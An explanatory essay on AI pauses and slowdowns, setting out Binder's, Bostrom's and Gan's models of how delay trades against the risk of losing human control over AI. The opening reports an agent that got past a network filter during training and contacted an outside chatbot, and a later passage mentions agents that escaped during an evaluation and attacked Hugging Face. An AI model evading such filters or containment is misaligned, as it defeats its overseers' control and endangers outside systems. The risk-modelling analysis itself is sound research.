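OpenAI paused more of its work in late September. According to Press Trust of India, it did so because an agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It gave no end date, but GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by November, so it had presumably resumed training by then.

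The safety work the companies described was mostly containment. OpenAI strengthened its controls on internal work with Astra and began to rewrite its safety rules. These changes may prevent another break-in, but people who ask for more time usually want it for long alignment research.

Progress didn't visibly slow. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by mid-September it led Epoch AI's index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's researchers also kept working, and according to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents they used was doubling roughly every month in early October. Customers did wait longer for a new model, because OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters attributed the cancellation to failures in internal safety tests.

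Even a complete two-week stop would have been hard to detect, since the index normally rises by only about half a point in that time. A large backlog could not have formed either. At recent rates, two weeks add less than 4 percent to the world's AI computing power and about 1.5 percent to the computing power a dollar buys. The companies kept their staff, investors and data centres, and researchers whose experiments had to wait could do other work. In a winter of several years, staff and investors would leave, and much of the hardware would be out of date by the time they returned.

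## Models that put numbers on delay and risk

The laboratory pauses of 2026 were too short to change the risk measurably, so any estimate of the effect of a longer delay has to come from a model. The available models are small. Each compares a step risk (the one-time risk of the transition to transformative AI), which safety work gradually reduces, with the losses from waiting. They differ mainly in which losses they include.

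### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits the simplest of these models, from 2021, to Damon Binder. In the model, humanity can build superintelligent AI in any year it chooses. If the AI is aligned, the danger is over for good, and if it is not, everyone dies. While humanity waits, safety work lowers the step risk *r*, the chance that the AI is misaligned, but each year there is a probability *s* that another catastrophe ends humanity. The best time to build the AI is when the chance of success, 1 − *r*, is growing at the rate *s*.

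If the step risk falls at a steady proportional rate *g*, the rule is to wait as long as

*r* > *s* / (*s* + *g*).

Suppose the step risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *g* about 0.105. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait 22 years, until the step risk is 0.9 percent. Waiting cuts its total risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the background danger is 1 percent a year, it should wait only 16 months, and the total risk hardly changes.

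Nobody can make a winter or a plateau end at the best time. In this example, with a background danger of 1 percent a year, any delay of more than 2.8 years leaves humanity worse off than no delay, even though safety work never slows. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, a delay would have to last about a century to do harm.

Further delay becomes harder to justify as the step risk shrinks. If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, a step risk of 10 percent has to fall by only 0.9 percent of its current level each year to make a short delay worthwhile, but a step risk of 1 percent has to fall by about 10 percent of its current level.

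People who face different dangers will also disagree about when to stop. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that number for *s* and build the AI at a step risk of almost 9 percent. Humanity as a whole might do better to wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

### Future generations or people alive today

In Binder's model, only humanity's survival has value, so delay is not a loss in itself. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) similarly argues that even very long delays in technology are worth accepting if they lower existential risk, at least for someone who weighs future people the same as present ones. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a reduction of one percentage point in that risk would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

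That figure compares the value of time with the value of safety but leaves out the danger of waiting. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Concern for future generations can also favour speed. Aschenbrenner's early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, as Bostrom summarises it, suggests that humanity is in a period when it is rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and that faster growth would shorten this period.

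In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead considers what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that aligned superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

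People can also wait for a safer launch. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate, 2.5 percent a year, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 0.07 percent. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*).

Because *m*₁ is so small, this is almost the same as Binder's rule with ordinary deaths in place of other catastrophes. Waiting now costs about 2.5 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, so the best delay is much shorter. These figures are calculated from Bostrom's formula:

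| Step risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays are best only if the risk is high. If the risk is moderate and safety work is slow, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. In the forecasting models, a plateau or a spending freeze delays transformative AI by one to four and a half years. That would be longer than the best delay in some of the table's cases and much too short in others.

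The recommended delay can depend more on whose lives a model counts than on anything about AI. With a step risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Binder's rule gives a best wait of 29 years if the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, while Bostrom's formula gives 8 months. Bostrom deliberately left out future generations and plans to cover them in later work. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive can accept all his mathematics and still want a longer delay.

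His results also depend heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the best delay in the same example would be almost 11 years. Discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the original best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the best delay is zero even with that discounting. Old and seriously ill people gain most from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay.

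### Why a later delay may be more useful

In these simple models, a year of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and divides the time into phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build AGI, and researchers have to study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins once developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their research.

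Bostrom imagines Phase 2 starting with a few weeks or months of extremely rapid progress, then about a year that is still fast. After that come several years at roughly the pace of Phase 1, followed by very slow fundamental research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years at the start of Phase 2.

Sometimes the best plan includes speeding up Phase 1. In one case, AGI would become available after five years by default, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." An AI winter or a hardware plateau before AGI would do roughly the opposite, because it would lengthen Phase 1, the less productive phase, without lengthening the more productive one.

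An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a year of safety work lowers the step risk by 5 percent in Phase 1 and by half at the start of Phase 2. A three-year delay in Phase 1 would reduce a risk of 20 percent to 17 percent. Researchers could achieve the same reduction with less than three months' work on the finished system. The early delay still helps unless it makes people less willing to pause later, which Bostrom warns could happen if they decide that an early pause was pointless.

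The length of a winter also wouldn't depend on the results of safety tests. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know whether the finished system carries a 1 percent risk, a 99 percent risk or something in between. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by a fifth, the developer runs another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. This strategy does better than any fixed delay.

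Most of the dangers Bostrom lists for a pause come from the politics of imposing one, such as cheating by countries that agreed to it, but some could also follow an AI winter. If the winter brought a recession, people might lose hope and see politics as a fight over limited resources, which would make conflict more likely.

Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress in each phase, so his model illustrates the argument for a late pause but is not independent evidence for it. The model also leaves out danger from the finished system before launch, apart from higher death rates in some versions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped during an evaluation, so studying a powerful system before release can be dangerous.

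### Gan's model of the most dangerous period

The economist Gan (2026) models this danger in more detail in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His model follows a single AI laboratory from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. Using judgements from the AI Futures Project, he assumes that at full speed this period takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

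Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Its speed depends on how much computing power the laboratory uses for research. If the total is *K* and research gets a share *x*,

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*).

The function *φ* makes research ten times faster from start to finish as AI improves. Computing power, *K*, doubles every six months, which alone doubles the speed of research every year. Together, the two effects make research 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

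The second equation describes safety knowledge, *S*, which grows at a rate that depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety:

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* × *y*.

At the usual share of 5 percent, *y* is 1 and *S* grows by *σ* = 0.086 a month. Knowledge acts on the hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not happened yet:

hazard = (*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*) × e^(−*S*).

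The term with *h* is the state risk of operating a model of capability *F*, and the term with *k* is the step risk of moving to a stronger one. A month of safety work at the usual rate lowers both by 8.3 percent at every later stage. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. About three quarters of *H* comes from the last three months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest.

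The 8.3 percent is derived from a judgement, not an experiment. The AI Futures Project judged that a government cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan modelled the cap as a one-year pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to reach that figure. The 75 percent is also a judgement, and a high one. Gan notes that one group of forecasters gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the extreme outcomes covered.

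### Why a pause differs from a plateau

In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a deliberate pause. After a year it has quadrupled, so the laboratory can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. In the safest plan he examines, the laboratory works only on safety for a year, then follows the original schedule while using all its spare computing power for safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent, but the laboratory must keep to the plan and go 30 months without serving customers.

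In this model, a pause can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A laboratory that stops for a year at the start and then resumes with its usual shares finishes only about five months late, because it has more chips by then. It therefore spends less time operating the most dangerous AI models, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the risk rises, because the laboratory spends the year with an AI model that is already dangerous.

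The benefit from catching up faster depends on step risk growing only in proportion to speed. People who worry about a compute overhang think very fast progress could be disproportionately dangerous, in which case the added danger might cancel or outweigh the benefit. If a plateau stops computing power from growing, it brings neither the benefit nor the danger of catching up. The laboratory spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

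Gan's results also weaken Bostrom's case for waiting until late to pause. He tested a one-year pause that moved research computing power to safety, and varied both how much more productive safety research became as AI improved and how much knowledge from weaker models still applied to stronger ones:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause |
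|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 |

Waiting was justified only if researchers would have better AI models to study later and early knowledge would also go out of date. Even then, starting research at the best time left a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting at once. But this comparison covers only the final 18 months, when all the AI models are already very capable, so it doesn't test Bostrom's claim that work done years earlier on much weaker systems is less productive.

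Growing computing power creates a different problem when two countries pause together. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. At the start of a joint pause, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement in secret. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have kept accumulating chips, so the leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond. In his example, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to prevent cheating for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

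These dates depend on what he assumes each country stands to gain or lose, but the general point is more robust. It also implies that a hardware plateau could make a deliberate pause easier to maintain, if governments wanted one, because a cheating country's catch-up time would not shrink during the pause if computing power stopped growing. He does not discuss this advantage.

### The same period without growth in computing power

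Gan's equations can also show what would happen if computing power stopped growing on the first day of the 18 months, which resembles a hardware plateau and a spending freeze at the same time. The results below are new calculations from his illustrative inputs, not findings from his papers.

Start with the length of the period. The speed-up from better AI is the same at each level of capability with or without more chips, so only the effect of computing power changes. At full speed, computing power doubles the speed of research every year. The amount of research in the 18 months, measured in months of work at the starting level of computing power, is

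(2^1.5 − 1) × 12 / ln 2 = 31.7.

With no growth in computing power, the laboratory therefore needs 31.7 months. A disproportionate share of the extra time comes in the second half of the rise in capability, when the danger is greatest. That half takes 7.6 months instead of 2.9.

The danger changes for two reasons. The laboratory operates each model for longer, which raises state risk, and researchers have longer to learn before each step. Let *u* be the factor by which growing computing power would have sped up research by the time the laboratory reached capability *F* at full speed. It rises from 1 to 2.83. Let *S*₀ be safety knowledge at that capability on the full-speed path, and *S* the knowledge on the slower one. The total hazard is then

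*H* = 0.381 × ∫₀¹ 9^*F* × (*u* + 1)/2 × e^(*S*₀ − *S*) d*F*.

The first two factors are Gan's full-speed hazard for each unit of capability. He splits it equally between state risk and step risk. State risk is multiplied by *u*, because the laboratory spends *u* times as long at that level, and step risk stays the same.

If researchers knew no more at each level than they would have known at full speed, *H* would rise from 1.39 to 2.43, and the probability of catastrophe to 91 percent. But safety research continues at its normal monthly rate during the extra months, so knowledge reaches 2.73 by the end instead of 1.55. This lowers the hazard at the last step by a further 69 percent. Over the whole period, *H* is 1.00, which gives a 63 percent probability of catastrophe.

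If the slowdown halves the monthly rate of learning, knowledge reaches only 1.36. *H* rises to 3.04 and the probability of catastrophe to 95 percent. The table also shows the results for a full-speed risk of 10 percent, with everything else unchanged:

| Monthly safety learning during the slowdown | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 10% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rate | 63% | 7% |
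| 85% of the normal rate | 75% | 10% |
| Half the normal rate | 95% | 21% |

The break-even rate is about 85 percent whatever the full-speed risk is, because changing that risk scales all the hazards equally. Meeting this rate is a stricter requirement than the earlier condition that safety work must slow less than AI progress does. AI progress averages 57 percent of its full speed in this case (18 divided by 31.7), so researchers end up knowing more than they would at full speed if they learn at more than 57 percent of their normal rate. Between 57 and 85 percent, the total risk is still higher than at full speed despite the added knowledge, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous models.

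This result depends a good deal on the split between state and step risk. If all the danger came from steps, the slowdown with normal learning would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 45 percent. If it all came from operating the models, the probability would stay at about 75 percent, because the extra learning would only offset the extra exposure.

A hardware plateau alone would have a much smaller effect. If better chips account for a quarter of the growth in computing power and spending keeps rising, computing power would double every eight months instead of every six. The period would last about 20 months, and with normal learning the risk would fall only to 73 percent.

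These examples all place the slowdown inside the most dangerous period, but an AI winter might end before that period starts. Gan's model contains no danger before the 18 months begin, so an earlier winter would change the risk only by changing how much researchers knew at the start. If safety work before the 18 months is a quarter as productive as it is later, a winter that added a year's worth of this earlier work would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, and one that removed a year's worth would raise it to 83 percent.

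### The number that decides the answer

In these models, whether a slowdown raises or lowers risk depends mainly on how much protection safety research adds while AI progress is slow. This is *g* in Binder's model and the growth rate of *S* in Gan's. An AI winter could push it below the break-even level by cutting safety budgets along with everything else. A hardware plateau might not affect it, depending on what safety research needs.

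The main version of Gan's model assumes that safety researchers' learning depends on their share of computing power, not on the amount. An eightfold increase in computing power therefore doesn't help them, and they lose nothing when the growth stops. In another version, half of their learning speeds up with the square root of the computing power they use. The slowdown then raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 79 percent, even if nobody cuts the safety share or dismisses anyone. Researchers still get an extra 14 months, but they miss the larger experiments that growing computing power would have allowed.

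Slower development can also raise the risk of catastrophe in Gan's results. He simulated a rule that slows the laboratory whenever the monthly hazard reaches a cap. With safety research a quarter as productive as he assumes, the rule raised the overall probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the laboratory had to go so slowly that many months at a lower hazard added up to more risk than a few months at a high one. For this result, he kept the full-speed risk at 75 percent regardless of how productive safety research was. When he instead kept the underlying dangers fixed, the rule made almost no difference.

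Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. Measuring this directly may be impossible, since a catastrophe that ends human control can happen only once. Researchers could measure some of the factors behind it, such as how often a safety method developed on one model still works on the next, and how much a safety team's results suffer when it has less computing power. Converting these measurements into a probability of catastrophe would still require judgement.
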